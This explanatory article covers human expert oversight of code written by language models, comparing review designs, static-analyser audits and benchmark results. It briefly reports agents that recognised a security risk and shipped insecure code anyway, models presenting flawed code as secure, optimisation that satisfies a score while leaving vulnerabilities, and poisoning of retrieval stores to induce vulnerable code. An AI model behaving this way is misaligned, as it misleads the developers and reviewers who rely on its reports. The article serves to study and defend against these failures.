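# Expert oversight of code written by language models: feedback, generation and final review

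## What expert-in-the-loop code generation is

In expert-in-the-loop code generation, a language model writes software in a process that depends on feedback, guidance or approval from a person with security or domain knowledge. The model turns a request in ordinary language into working code within minutes. Working code can still contain a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker can use, and the person who requested the code often cannot see the flaw. In an example from *Insecure by design?* (Glas, Nirschl and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, wrote a function that lets visitors upload files to a website. The function worked, but it also let visitors overwrite other files on the server and upload malicious programs.

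An expert can guide the model toward secure patterns as it writes, give feedback on what it has written, and review the result before deployment.

### One request, from prompt to deployment

Suppose a developer at an online shop asks a coding assistant for a password-reset page. A customer types an email address, receives a link, chooses a new password and returns to the page they came from.

The first step is guidance. A security expert may have written house rules that go into every prompt of this sort: the link must carry a long random code, expire soon and work only once. The page must also give the same answer whether or not the address belongs to a customer, so that an attacker can't use it to find out who has an account. The expert can also step in partway, for instance by reading the assistant's plan before it writes any code.

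The model then writes a draft, and usually a static analyser, commonly CodeQL or Semgrep, checks it for flaws without running it. If the draft pastes the typed email address straight into a database query, the analyser can flag it, normally with a number from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of types of software weakness. This flaw is CWE-89, SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands where the program expects data. Surikov (2026) works with nine CWE entries in *Securing AI-Generated Code*, including CWE-798 for passwords written directly into the code and CWE-22 for file paths that lead out of the permitted folder.

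The expert now reads the draft and the analyser's report, and gives feedback on both. A good place to look is the last step of the reset page, which sends the customer back where they came from. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) describes GPT-4o code that was supposed to allow redirects only to example.com. An address such as "https://example.com@evil.com" could slip through because it starts with the permitted address, although a browser would go to evil.com. The model had already criticised and revised this code and frequently presented the result as secure, and the static analysers did not flag it. When the researchers added a cue such as "open redirect risks", the model found the remaining holes and fixed them. This is a single example, and the researchers did not count how often such cues work, but it shows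 that the expert may need only to name the danger in a few words.

A repaired draft has to go through the checks again. In Surikov's automated pipeline, 15–22% of the model's fixes introduced at least one new type of finding.

Finally, the developer opens a pull request, a proposed code change that others can review before it joins the main code. Here it would contain the new page and the edits to the existing login screen. The final review is the last human check before the team merges or deploys the code, and the reviewer can reject it. The reviewer can also judge how the page behaves inside the whole system, for example whether setting a new password also logs out a thief who is already using the account. If something goes wrong after deployment, the team can add what it learns back into the house rules.

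### Where the feedback goes

The expert's remark about the redirect can do its work once or many times, depending on what the team does with it.

In the simplest form, the expert's remark goes into the conversation and the model repairs the page, but the remark is not kept for later use. If another developer asks for a login page with the same kind of redirect next month, the expert has to catch the flaw again. Firouzi and Ghafari surveyed 2025 papers from leading software-engineering venues and found this to be the normal pattern.

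A team can instead store the remark. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) means finding relevant stored documents and adding them to the prompt before the model answers. When the second developer asks for the login page, the system would add the note "check the host name of a redirect, not just the text of the address" to the prompt. The model stays the same, and the team can delete a bad note as soon as it finds it. Until then, the bad note affects every similar request, which is one reason Firouzi and Ghafari propose that two reviewers approve each note before the system can retrieve it.

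The remark can also become training material. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on selected examples, which changes its weights, the numbers that determine its output. A company might fine-tune on a few thousand requests paired with securely written pages. Preference training fine-tunes the model on pairs of answers to favour the one marked better. For example, the expert ranks the reset page with the strict redirect check above the page with the loose one. The model can then apply the lesson without a note in the prompt, but nobody can remove the effect of a single mistaken ranking by editing the weights.

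Training also makes the link between what the expert meant and what the model learns less direct. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) warns that if a score is unreliable, optimisation can reward edits that satisfy the score but leave the vulnerability in place. The warning covers both the repair of a single program and reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on scores for its own output.

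*SoK* (2026), a survey of secure code generation by Patir and colleagues, concludes that models usually have the security concepts available but often fail to identify exactly where in the code a principle has to become a concrete defence. If so, an expert's remark that "this line checks the wrong part of the address" is much more useful than "validate all redirects".

### Who can judge what

A security expert knows how attackers exploit software. On the reset page, they can judge whether an outsider could guess the code in the link or bypass the redirect check. A domain expert knows what the software must do in its field, such as medicine or payments. A payments firm, for example, might block transfers out of an account for a day after a password reset. Code that omits this rule wouldn't look wrong, and a security expert from outside the firm would have no particular reason to ask about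 it.

Coding agents (models that can edit files and run commands by themselves) seem to do worst with unwritten rules of this kind. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) gave six agents 450 programming tasks derived from 150 real vulnerabilities, with specifications that never mention security. The agents almost never secured their code against weaknesses that depend on an unstated policy. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026), a study of software that people build by describing it to an agent, likewise lists "hidden security rules" among the causes of failure. Neither result shows that a domain expert would have supplied the missing rule, and Wu and colleagues switched off the agents' means of consulting a human. But a model cannot reliably work out a rule that only the people who run the business know, so somebody has to write it down.

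An ordinary developer can judge whether the page works and fits the rest of the code, but may be less able to judge whether it is secure. Glas and colleagues argue that less experienced developers tend to treat working code as good code because they do not know what else to look for. Experienced developers are better at spotting insecure code, but interviews that Glas and colleagues cite found that developers were more confident in their ability to catch flaws than their performance justified. Someone in the process needs the knowledge to catch a given flaw. One person may have all these kinds of knowledge, and in a small firm probably has to.

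### Approving and monitoring

A person who must approve the code and a person who monitors it may look at the same screen, but the reset page stays in its pull request until the approver accepts it. If the person is only monitoring, the page goes live without their approval, and they may not stop it in time.

Firouzi and Ghafari's design requires expert approval. Software scores each draft to help the experts set priorities, but only the experts can end the loop. Surikov's research pipeline does not require approval. It generates code, scans it, has the model fix it, scans again, and records a pass when two analysers, CodeQL and Bandit, find nothing. Someone following a run on its dashboard would be a monitor.

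Early coding assistants only made suggestions, so no code was used until a developer approved it. Agents that use tools and deploy software have changed this. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), a survey of security in agent-written software, identifies the central risk as the agents' growing authority combined with limited oversight of their actions. It adds that most existing defences and benchmarks still assume an assistant that only makes suggestions. The power to approve code also provides little oversight if the approver accepts everything. This is a real possibility because of automation bias, the tendency to check a machine's output less than it needs.

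### How often generated code is insecure

Concern about this goes back to the first widely used assistants. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) recounts how Pearce and colleagues tested GitHub Copilot on scenarios built around high-risk weaknesses and found that about 40% of the 1,689 programs it produced were vulnerable. That figure is now dated, and it never applied to code in general, because the scenarios made serious mistakes easy.

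Kadam's own measurements are a more useful guide to the situation in October 2026. They come from a larger comparison of techniques for improving generated code and cover thirteen current models. One benchmark, SusVibes, turns changes that fixed vulnerabilities in real projects into tasks for coding agents, and tests function and security separately. Every frontier model, closed or open-weight (one whose weights anyone can download), had a functional pass rate 38 to 44 percentage points higher than its security pass rate. On roughly four tasks in ten, the agent's code worked but was insecure. Another benchmark, BaxBench, has models write the server side of a web application and then runs working exploits against it.

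The figure the trade press cites most comes from Veracode, a company that sells security testing. The press release for its annual report, *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), recommends several Veracode products to fix the problem, so the company has a commercial interest in a bad result. The table lists Veracode's result alongside the others.

| Source | Models, all 2026 tests | What counts as success | Share of tasks |
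|---|---|---|---|
| Kadam, on BaxBench | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 4 Argon (October) | Code works and withstands exploits | 56–59% |
| Kadam, on BaxBench | Leading open-weight models, such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 (October) | Code works and withstands exploits | 40–52% |
| Wu and colleagues | Six agents, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol (October) | Code works and withstands a replayed attack | 16–25% |
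| Veracode | Eleven models, led by GPT-5.5 (July) | Code passes Veracode's security test | 50–68% |
| Surikov | Four Claude models, from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.8 (August) | CodeQL and Bandit raise no alarm on the first draft | 31–54% |

These numbers cannot be averaged into one rate. Wu and colleagues chose hard cases, favouring large projects and vulnerabilities whose repair touched many files, so their 25% gives little indication of how agents would do on a routine web form. It still gives some indication of the gap between producing working code and producing secure code, because the same six agents produced working code on 74% to 91% of the tasks.

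Kadam and Veracode seem to disagree about whether more capable models write more secure code. In Kadam's data, security rises with capability, with a correlation of 0.97 between the thirteen models' scores on hard programming contests and their scores on BaxBench. Veracode describes progress as stalled, with an average pass rate of 56% across more than 100 models, compared with 55% in its first report. Its best score fell from 72% for GPT-5 Mini in the October 2025 test (Veracode, 2025) to 68% for GPT-5.5.

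Part of the explanation is probably that Veracode averages very different pass rates. Its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* gives 83% for SQL injection and 87% for cryptography, but 15% for cross-site scripting (planting a script in a page that other people will open) and 12% for log injection (forging entries in a system's records). The overall 56% describes none of these well. Veracode also tested raw models, without the tools that agents use to run and check their work. Kadam compared strong and weak models at one date, so the comparison cannot show a trend over the years. Kadam's evidence seems better for judging whether a stronger current model writes safer code by default, because it includes newer models and actual attacks. But the SusVibes gap remains wide for the strongest models, so reviewers still have many flaws to find in a better model's code, though fewer than in a weaker model's.

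Giving the model more security knowledge would not necessarily close that gap. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* reports that in 90 of 434 runs the agent recognised the risk and shipped the insecure code anyway. *SecureVibe* (2026) compares secure and insecure solutions on SusVibes and finds that agents planned and tested less effectively for unstated security requirements in the insecure ones. Sometimes those agents made a generic attempt at security that missed the actual flaw. In principle, a person who can insist on a particular defence and refuse code without it addresses both problems. This takes that person's time, however, and Glas and colleagues warn that the volume and speed of generated code can overwhelm manual review.

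### How to read the evidence

Every rate in the table depends on which programs are judged vulnerable. Researchers score a tool or model against labels they treat as correct, called the ground truth, and here human reviewers usually set those labels. Firouzi and Ghafari had one trained reviewer read 1,080 programs and a second independently check 108 of them, with a faculty expert to settle disputes. Each label covered only the weakness that the task targeted, so a program labeled "secure" could still contain a different flaw.

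Two measures describe how well a check performs. Recall is the share of real flaws that it finds, and precision is the share of its alarms that are real. Suppose reviewers find 40 vulnerable pages among 100 password-reset pages, and an analyser raises 25 alarms, of which 20 are correct. Its precision is 80% and its recall is 50%. A team using this analyser would come to trust it because most of its alarms are correct, even though half of the vulnerable pages would be released unnoticed.

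Automated tests can also have cruder flaws. The five security experts working with Wu and colleagues found that many of the tests they had inherited checked a program's text rather than its behaviour, so a program could sometimes pass by including the right comment. The experts rewrote the tests.

Different kinds of evidence on expert oversight address different questions. A proposed design, such as Firouzi and Ghafari's store of expert notes, shows how the parts could fit together, but someone has to build and test it to find out how many flaws it would catch. Comparisons of automated checks with expert judgement can show which flaws the tools miss, to the extent that the experts' labels are right. In experiments on models, researchers change the training or the prompt and count the resulting flaws. These experiments can establish cause and effect, but only for the model and tasks tested,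 and newer models have replaced most of the models in published work.

Only experiments on people can isolate what a human reviewer adds or overlooks, but they usually involve short tasks and small groups. Records from repositories and companies cover real work under real deadlines, but it is hard to establish cause from them. A team that reviews carefully may also write careful prompts, and the records seldom allow anyone to separate the two effects. A case report can prove that something happened at least once and describe in detail how. Surveys record what developers believe about their own checking, and the interviews that Glas and colleagues cite are a good reason not to treat those beliefs as a measure of how well developers check.

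## Proposed designs for the full cycle

In February 2026 Firouzi and Ghafari published a design that covers all three points where an expert can act. Stored expert notes guide the model before it writes, experts comment on its drafts, and a draft is finished only when the experts decide it is. SANER (2026), a software-engineering conference, listed the design as a twenty-minute talk among its workshops and tutorials. Firouzi and Ghafari call the framework conceptual and report no test of it. Even so, it is specific enough to show where such a system would probably help and where it could go wrong.

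### The parts of the framework

The framework has three "agents" and a store of guidance. Two of the agents are software, and the third is a group of at least two human experts.

The prompt agent receives the developer's request. It searches the store for relevant guidance, fits what it finds into a limited space in the prompt, and has one or more language models write the code. In later rounds it also passes on the current draft and any comments from the experts. The refinement rule is:

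next draft = LLM(context, current draft, expert guidance)

Here LLM is the language model, and the context is the material the prompt agent has assembled for that round. Expert guidance is optional in each round.

The security agent runs static analysers on every draft and uses language models to look for vulnerabilities and explain them. It then produces a machine-readable report, with counts of findings by severity and suggested fixes, and a second report for the experts. It also scores the draft to help the experts set priorities.

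The experts review the security agent's report and send back short comments on specific sections of code. If they disagree with the report, whether over a flaw the tools missed or a false alarm, the system stores their feedback for similar cases in future.

Storing only disagreements makes some sense. If CodeQL catches database queries built from raw user input, it will catch them next time, and an expert's note about them would add little. The drawback is that the model gets no warning from the experts about flaws the tools can detect, so it may keep making them and need an extra round each time, unless public guidance covers them.

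That public guidance, the other half of the store, contains vendors' security advisories, descriptions of common vulnerability patterns, and entries from Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public list of specific flaws in released software. The system keeps it separate from the experts' notes and gives the notes priority.

### The open redirect, from draft to stored note

Firouzi and Ghafari motivate the design with the redirect check written by GPT-4o that could let "https://example.com@evil.com" through. The code split the address into parts with a standard function, urlparse, but never compared the resulting host name with the permitted one. Percent-encoded addresses, which replace characters with codes such as %40 for @, could also get through.

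The model missed these holes when it criticised its own code using a technique called Recursive Critiques Improvement. The static analysers missed them too, and the model repaired the check only after it received a specific hint.

In the proposed framework, this draft would reach the experts with a clean security report. If an expert spots the problem and disagrees with the report, the expert's comment, "check the host name that the parser returns", goes back to the model for the next round and becomes a candidate for the store. Once a second reviewer approves the comment, the prompt agent can retrieve it when another developer asks for a login page with a redirect.

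There is no evidence yet for that last step. Firouzi and Ghafari saw that a hint led to a repair of the program it was given for, but they describe no experiment in which a stored note improved a different program. When they introduce the framework, they present the idea that expert feedback generalises to similar cases as a hypothesis, but their conclusion presents it as a finding.

It might work, because the model repaired the check as soon as it had the right cue, so it seems to have had the necessary knowledge. But a stored note is harder to use than a live comment. The model receives the note before the code exists, possibly alongside several others, and has to work out where it applies.

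The researchers also knew what kind of flaw to look for, because each task in their data targeted one known weakness. Someone reviewing an ordinary pull request does not have that advantage and has to think of possible flaws, such as open redirects, unaided.

### How much the system trusts a note

Each note has a trust weight between 0 and 1:

trust = min(1, base trust + α × number of approvers + β × success rate)

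The base trust is the starting confidence in a note. The constants α and β set how much the approvals and the note's track record count, and "min" stops the total from exceeding 1. A note still waiting for its second approval has a trust of 0, and the system does not retrieve it.

The success rate changes each time the system uses the note:

new success rate = (1 − η) × old success rate + η × outcome

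The outcome is 1 if the experts approved the resulting code and it passed the team's automated acceptance checks, and 0 otherwise. Those checks might require that all tests pass and the analysers find no serious problems. The learning rate η is above 0 and at most 1, and a higher value gives recent uses more influence.

Firouzi and Ghafari suggest 0.5 as a starting success rate but leave most of the other values open. As an illustration, if the base trust is 0.4, two approvers add 0.1 each, and the success rate has a weight β of 0.2, a new note has a trust of 0.4 + 2 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.7. With a learning rate of 0.2, one accepted use raises the success rate from 0.5 to 0.6 and the trust to 0.72.

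| History of the note (illustrative values) | Success rate | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| New, with two approvals | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| One accepted use | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| One rejected use | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| Five accepted uses in a row | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Ten rejected uses in a row | 0.05 | 0.61 |

Guidance that always fails still keeps a trust of 0.6, because the base trust and the approvals never decline. A team could choose constants that give the track record more influence. With a base trust of 0.1 and β at 0.7, for example, trust could range from 0.3 to 1. But it would still have a floor, and the design has no rule that retires a failing note automatically, so somebody has to notice the note and change it. An edited note goes back to a trust of 0 until two people approve the new version.

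### Which notes reach the prompt

When a request comes in, the system scores each stored item:

retrieval score = source priority × trust × relevance

Relevance measures how well the item matches the request in meaning and wording. Experts' notes have a higher source priority than public material. The system first takes the best-scoring notes above a threshold, up to a fixed number of places. If places remain, it fills them with public items that meet a separate threshold.

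Suppose the priority is 1 for notes and 0.6 for public material. A note on redirects with a trust of 0.7 and a relevance of 0.8 scores 0.56. A public article with a trust of 0.8 and a relevance of 0.9 scores 0.43. If the article contradicts the note, perhaps because it recommends checking only how the address begins, the system applies a penalty:

reduced score = κ × retrieval score

The factor κ lies between 0 and 1. At 0.5, one of the few values that Firouzi and Ghafari suggest, the article falls to 0.22, and a threshold of 0.3 would exclude it. The system also sends the conflicting pair to the experts. Firouzi and Ghafari do not explain how software would recognise that two pieces of advice contradict each other, which could be difficult when they use different words for the same defence.

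These rules depend heavily on the experts being right. Even if the redirect note had failed every time, it would still score 0.48 in this example, above a threshold of 0.4. If enough notes pass the threshold to fill every place, no public material is included. Older notes would then keep out even a highly relevant advisory published that morning about a new kind of attack. A team could reserve a place for recent public items, but the published rule does not include this.

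### Mistakes that the store could reinforce

Firouzi and Ghafari say that the trust weight reflects how well guidance performs in real deployments. However, the formula counts a success when reviewers accept the code and the automated checks pass, so a later security breach does not change the success rate.

When reviewers miss a flaw, the guidance that produced it gains trust. Suppose two reviewers approve a note that recommends the loose redirect check. The model follows the note, the analysers flag nothing, and the same reviewers accept the code because they still think the check is safe. After five such programs, the note's trust has risen from 0.70 to 0.77, and all five programs are vulnerable.

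The success rate can also mislead when a prompt contains several notes. If there were three, the formula seems to give them equal credit or blame, even if only one affected the code. For example, a good note about redirects would lose trust if the draft had an unrelated flaw in its database query.

One improvement would be to measure success by whether the code withstands attacks, as well as by whether it is approved. *SoK* recommends that future systems run both functional and exploit tests on generated code, find where the defence fails, and have the model revise it without breaking the code's function. Firouzi and Ghafari's acceptance checks could include such tests. But exploit tests take a lot of work to write and depend on the web framework in use, and *SoK* acknowledges that they are hard to scale to whole applications.

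An attacker might also poison the store by deliberately adding bad guidance. *CodePoisonRAG* (2026) points out that when a model uses retrieval, the security of the generated code depends on the integrity of the stored knowledge as well as on the model. *Exploring the Security Threats of Knowledge Base Poisoning in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (2025) found in its experiments that a very small number of vulnerable examples in the store led CodeLlama, an older open-weight model, to produce vulnerable code in a large share of cases. The code still worked about as well as before, so ordinary tests would give little warning.

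That store contained code examples, whereas Firouzi and Ghafari's would contain notes that two different people have approved. Requiring two approvals is a reasonable defence against one careless or malicious contributor, but it fails if both reviewers overlook the same problem. Public items also receive a trust weight, but the design does not mention a second approver for them.

### The predecessor without experts

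The framework extends LLMSecGuard, which Kavian, Pourhashem Kallehbasti and colleagues, including Firouzi and Ghafari, presented in *LLM Security Guard for Code* (2024). The earlier paper starts from a very similar observation about hints but draws a different conclusion.

The researchers took a question about encryption from the programming forum Stack Overflow and asked ChatGPT 3.5 for a secure version of the code. The answer repeated the original flaws. They then gave detailed instructions, including not to use hard-coded secrets. The new code used a better encryption mode but still contained a hard-coded password and a fixed salt, a value that should be random for each password. When they asked about the line with the salt, the model explained the danger and corrected the line. When they asked whether the code had any other security risks, it missed the hard-coded password. It suggested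 a secure alternative only after they pointed to that line.

Kavian and colleagues concluded that the model needs a list of specific problems and their locations, and that novice developers cannot supply one, so they used static analysers to produce it. Their system, LLMSecGuard, sends the request to a language model, scans the result with Semgrep and Weggli (an analyser for C and C++), and turns any findings into a new prompt. It stops when the analysers find nothing or after a set number of rounds, and gives the user the code with any remaining findings. A separate benchmark agent regularly tests the available models on security tasks and ranks them, so the system can send requests to the highest-ranked one.

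This design costs little to run and needs no expert, but it can repair only what the analysers report. Semgrep did not flag the redirect check, so a loop that relied on it would have stopped after the first draft and returned the code with a clean report. The 2026 framework uses people in place of LLMSecGuard's stopping rule. The same team's later audit of 1,080 programs gave them a broader reason for this change, because the tools often disagreed with human reviewers.

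LLMSecGuard did not have a real test either. Kavian and colleagues planned to give two groups of developers the same tasks, let one group use language models freely and restrict the other to LLMSecGuard, and then compare the time taken and the number and severity of vulnerabilities, but their paper contains no results. A similar system, *Codexity* (2024), was tested on a benchmark of 751 vulnerable programs. It fed the findings of two other static analysers, Infer and CppCheck, back to language models and prevented 60% of the vulnerabilities. This suggests a loop without experts can remove many flaws, though the models were those of early 2024 and the test didn't measure how many more an expert would have caught.

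### Domain experts who write the tests

Security experts can miss business rules. *The Expert Validation Framework (EVF)* (Gren and Dobslaw, 2026) proposes putting domain experts in charge instead. Gren and Dobslaw designed the framework for software that contains generative AI, such as a system that answers employees' questions about company policy. Their examples come from human resources, law, finance and healthcare, so applying it to generated code involves some extrapolation.

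The process has four stages. Domain experts first specify what the system should do and what would count as unacceptable. They then compile the knowledge the system will use and keep it up to date. In the third stage, validation, they develop tests in conversation with the AI. For software that handles patient intake forms, the AI might propose test cases such as a child with divorced parents or a patient with several insurers. The expert decides whether to include them and adds cases the AI missed. After deployment, the experts monitor the system, and each problem that users find becomes a new test. The technical team can't overrule the experts on questions about their field.

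This approach could help with generated code at the payments firm that blocks transfers for a day after a password reset. A payments expert would write the rule into the specification before the model starts, and supply a test that resets a password and then attempts a transfer. The test would catch a missing rule in every later version, even when no payments expert reads the code. An expert's note in Firouzi and Ghafari's store only makes the model more likely to apply the rule.

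Gren and Dobslaw report that a system typically needs three to five rounds of refinement before it satisfies the experts. The first review of an organisation's knowledge often leads to a large effort to update its documents, so the experts' workload rises before it falls. Suitable people are also hard to find, because many domain experts have never maintained a set of tests, and many technical staff don't know the domain well enough to judge the results. Gren and Dobslaw suggest using tools that need no programming and hiring people with more technical skill in departments such as human resources.

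Experts also disagree with each other. Gren and Dobslaw found that validation often revealed that senior staff interpreted company policy in conflicting ways. They propose settling these conflicts when the organisation assembles its knowledge, ideally with one clear owner for each area. Firouzi and Ghafari require two approvals for a note but do not explain what happens when one reviewer approves and the other objects.

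| Design | Who or what finds the problems | What ends the loop | What carries over to later work | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMSecGuard, by Kavian and colleagues | Static analysers | No findings, or the limit on rounds | Rankings of the models | None reported |
| The framework of Firouzi and Ghafari | Analysers, language models and at least two security experts | The experts' decision | Approved notes | None |
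| Expert Validation Framework, by Gren and Dobslaw | Domain experts, with tests they own | The experts' approval, then monitoring | Specifications, documents and tests | "Early tests", without figures |

Neither of the designs that involve experts comes with a measurement of how many flaws it prevents. A fair test of Firouzi and Ghafari's framework would compare the same model with and without the stored notes, on programs that the experts who wrote the notes had never seen. The test should score the programs by whether attacks on them work, because the reviewers' approval is already part of the system. The researchers would also need to record how many hours the experts spent.

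### The case against relying on people

Livshits (2026), in *LLMs + Security = Trouble*, argues that adding a person to the process can make it weaker. The argument has four premises:

1. The most serious flaws usually sit behind long chains of unusual conditions, and a large program has too many possible paths for any tool to explore.
2. AI checkers therefore leave some flaws behind, and an attacker with a stronger model or more time can find them.
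3. Formal verification, which proves mathematically that code matches a specification, could give firmer guarantees. But unless it is fully automatic, it keeps asking the developer to confirm specifications, resolve ambiguities and judge failures.
4. Developers who build software by describing it to a model tend to accept all changes by default.

Livshits concludes that the person is likely to become the weak point. On this view, it is better to enforce fixed security rules while the model writes, for example through constrained decoding, which prevents it from producing code that breaks them.

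The first two premises are strong. They are reasons to doubt the security agent in Firouzi and Ghafari's framework, and to some extent the experts too, since a human reader also can't follow every path through a large program. Code that passes review today may still have flaws that attackers could find with next year's models.

Livshits supports the third premise with two systems that other researchers built. Astrogator restates a request in a precise form for the user to confirm, then checks the generated code against it. In a test on 1,260 programs, it verified 83% of the correct ones and identified 92% of the incorrect ones, leaving the rest to a person. ARC checks statements against written policies and almost never approves an invalid one. Because it is so strict, it confirmed only 15.6% of the valid statements, so many good answers could have to wait for a human.

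The conclusion depends heavily on the fourth premise, which has the least support. Livshits's position paper contains no experiment or count of how often developers accept everything. The premise also describes developers who want to finish a task quickly, but a reviewer whose job is to find flaws may behave differently.

People also have to supply some of the fixed rules. A rule that requires a bounds check before every array access fits almost any program, and Livshits argues that most security fixes are small and local enough for rules of this kind. But only the shop knows which addresses its redirects should allow, and only the payments firm knows about its one-day block, so someone has to state those rules before a machine can enforce them.

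Morkonda, Selim and Assal make a related argument in *Security of LLM-generated Code* (May 2026), based on a comparison of seven coding tools. They gave each tool 81 Python tasks that invite common weaknesses. Depending on the tool, 73% to 90% of the programs had at least one flaw. The tools, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, were already old when the paper came out.

The flaw counts are also rough because they come from CodeQL and GPT-4o. GPT-4o reported 20 cases of unsafe deserialisation, which means turning untrusted data into program objects in a way that can let an attacker run code. But the researchers found that the programs used only safe functions for deserialisation, so some of GPT-4o's alarms were probably false.

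Morkonda and colleagues' argument about developers depends less on the exact rate. Developers use these tools to save time, so it makes little sense to expect them to spend that time checking security. Most have no security training, and many trust generated code more than they should. Language models can often identify vulnerabilities in their own output, and some of the tools delivered code with a comment that it was highly insecure. Morkonda and colleagues conclude that tools should be secure by default and that developers should not have to verify the result.

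Of the 995 flaws they counted, 381 exposed sensitive information, and 69% of those came from leaving on the debug mode of Flask, a popular framework for Python websites. That setting accounts for about a quarter of all the flaws. If the tools switched debug mode off by default, nobody would have to look for it, and having two experts do so would waste their time.

The claim that models can check themselves is less convincing. GPT-4o criticised its own redirect check but still presented it as secure, and ChatGPT 3.5 missed a hard-coded password when asked about remaining risks. Both models confirmed the problem once someone named it. These are older models, and newer ones may need fewer hints. But a model that can confirm a flaw when asked about it may not be able to find that flaw alone. A secure default requires a model that can find flaws alone, or a rule that someone has written in advance.

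### What the designers could answer

Firouzi and Ghafari do not discuss these arguments, but their design suggests a good reply. Livshits, like Morkonda and colleagues, is mainly worried about the developer who requested the code. Under the framework, that developer does not have to verify anything, because security experts make the decision. An expert could write "never leave debug mode on" once, and every developer would benefit without knowing about the rule. So experts can be in the loop even if developers are not. The redirect had passed every automated check, which also shows why an expert might be worth the expense.

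The difficulty is the experts' time. If a team generates 40 changes a day, each change needs two rounds, and two experts each spend ten minutes on every round, the team needs about 27 hours of expert time a day, or more than three full-time experts. These numbers are illustrative, as Firouzi and Ghafari give no estimate.

Better notes would only partly reduce this workload, because a good note can spare the model a second round but the experts must still approve every draft. Even if every draft were right the first time, the team in this example would need about 13 hours a day to review them. Reviewers with that workload might start to accept whatever looks reasonable, and Livshits's fourth premise would then apply to the experts too. In this framework the damage would spread, because each careless approval also raises trust in the notes behind the code.

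A team could save time by sending only some drafts to the experts. If the choice had depended on the security agent's score, the redirect check might have skipped expert review, because the analysers had found nothing wrong with it. Choosing by what the code does would be safer, so that anything involving logins, payments or redirects goes to an expert even when the tools report no problem. This would mean dropping Firouzi and Ghafari's rule that an expert must approve every draft, but it would leave the reviewers more time for the code where a mistake would do the most harm.

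## Automated checks and correction compared with expert judgement

If experts can't read every draft, a team needs to know what its tools would miss. Firouzi and Ghafari examined this in the audit behind their framework. They compared the output of CodeQL and Semgrep with human reviewers' labels for 1,080 Python programs written by GPT-4o.

### The 1,080-program audit

The programs came from 108 tasks, each run ten times. Each task makes it easy to introduce one weakness from the CWE Top 25, a list of the most dangerous types. GPT-4o had already criticised and revised each program before a PhD student and a master's student, supervised by a faculty expert, read the code. The students were trained for the job but were not experienced security professionals.

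The reviewers judged 39% of the programs (about 421) vulnerable and 61% secure. Semgrep rated 60% secure and CodeQL 80%. Semgrep's total was close to the reviewers' because its errors happened to nearly cancel out. It raised about 210 false alarms and missed about 194 vulnerable programs.

The counts in this table are approximate because they are calculated from the published recall and precision. The last row is calculated from the other three.

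| Check | Recall | Precision | Vulnerable programs found | Vulnerable programs missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 0.34 | 0.67 | 143 | 278 | 71 |
| Semgrep | 0.54 | 0.52 | 227 | 194 | 210 |
| Both raise an alarm | 0.30 | 0.76 | 126 | 295 | 40 |
| At least one raises an alarm | 0.58 | 0.50 | 244 | 177 | 241 |

CodeQL found about 143 of the 421 vulnerable programs. A team that ran both tools and acted on every alarm would still release about 177 vulnerable programs, and half of its alarms would be false. If the team acted only when both tools agreed, its alarms would be more reliable, but it would miss seven in ten vulnerable programs.

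The published figures for CodeQL are slightly inconsistent. Its recall and precision imply that it matched the human label on about 68% of the programs, but the paper reports 61%, and rounding is too small to explain the gap. A tool that called every program secure would also match 61% of the labels, so by the paper's figure CodeQL is no more accurate than that. By the recalculated figure it is slightly more accurate, but in either case it misses about two thirds of the flaws.

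GPT-4o is an old model, so its 39% is a poor guide to current ones. The reviewers also checked each program for only one CWE, so nobody verified the other weaknesses that both analysers often reported. If the published precision counts those reports as errors, some of the "false" alarms may be real flaws.

The audit also casts doubt on other research. Of the nine 2025 studies of secure code generation that Firouzi and Ghafari surveyed, five used CodeQL. Researchers who evaluate their method this way can report an improvement when the remaining flaws are just ones that CodeQL doesn't detect.

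### How far experts agree with each other

The comparison assumes that the human labels are right. Firouzi and Ghafari report a Cohen's kappa of 0.94 between their two reviewers on the 108 programs that both read. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

Experts in another study agreed far less. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026), two software-engineering experts, with eight and seven years of experience, classified 50 generated programs as secure or insecure. They agreed on only 33, with a kappa of 0.36. One expert called 30 of the programs secure and the other only 17.

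Much of the difference probably arises because the two groups were asked different questions. Firouzi and Ghafari's reviewers had to decide whether one named weakness was present. The two experts had to decide whether a program contained any vulnerability exploitable in the context of its task, which is much closer to what a final reviewer does. The 0.94 may also be somewhat inflated, because the paper reports it after describing how the reviewers discussed their disagreements.

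In 15 of the 17 disagreements, the same expert was stricter. So the two seem to have differed mainly in how much risk they would accept, and a written standard might have brought them closer. Without one, whether a draft passes final review could depend on who reads it. Fifty programs is a small sample, but the disagreements are a reason to be careful with any "expert label" that answers a broad question.

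### What happens when a model revises its own code

The programs in the audit had already been through self-correction, and 39% were still vulnerable. When GPT-4o criticised something specific in its own code, such as a named function or line, 64% of the resulting programs were secure, compared with 56% when it gave general advice such as "sanitize inputs". This correlation may not be causal, because GPT-4o may have produced both better criticism and better code on tasks that were easier for it.

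Earlier work found that revision can make code worse. In *Artificial-Intelligence Generated Code Considered Harmful*, Chong, Yao and Neamtiu (2024) had GPT-4o write C programs, checked them with several tools, and asked the model to remove the problems the tools found. It fixed some and added others, sometimes in files that had been clean. When they asked for fewer lines of code, without mentioning security, 43% of the security issues reported by one analyser disappeared. The result is two years old and concerns one model, but it shows that the number of alarms can fall for reasons other than a better understanding of the flaw.

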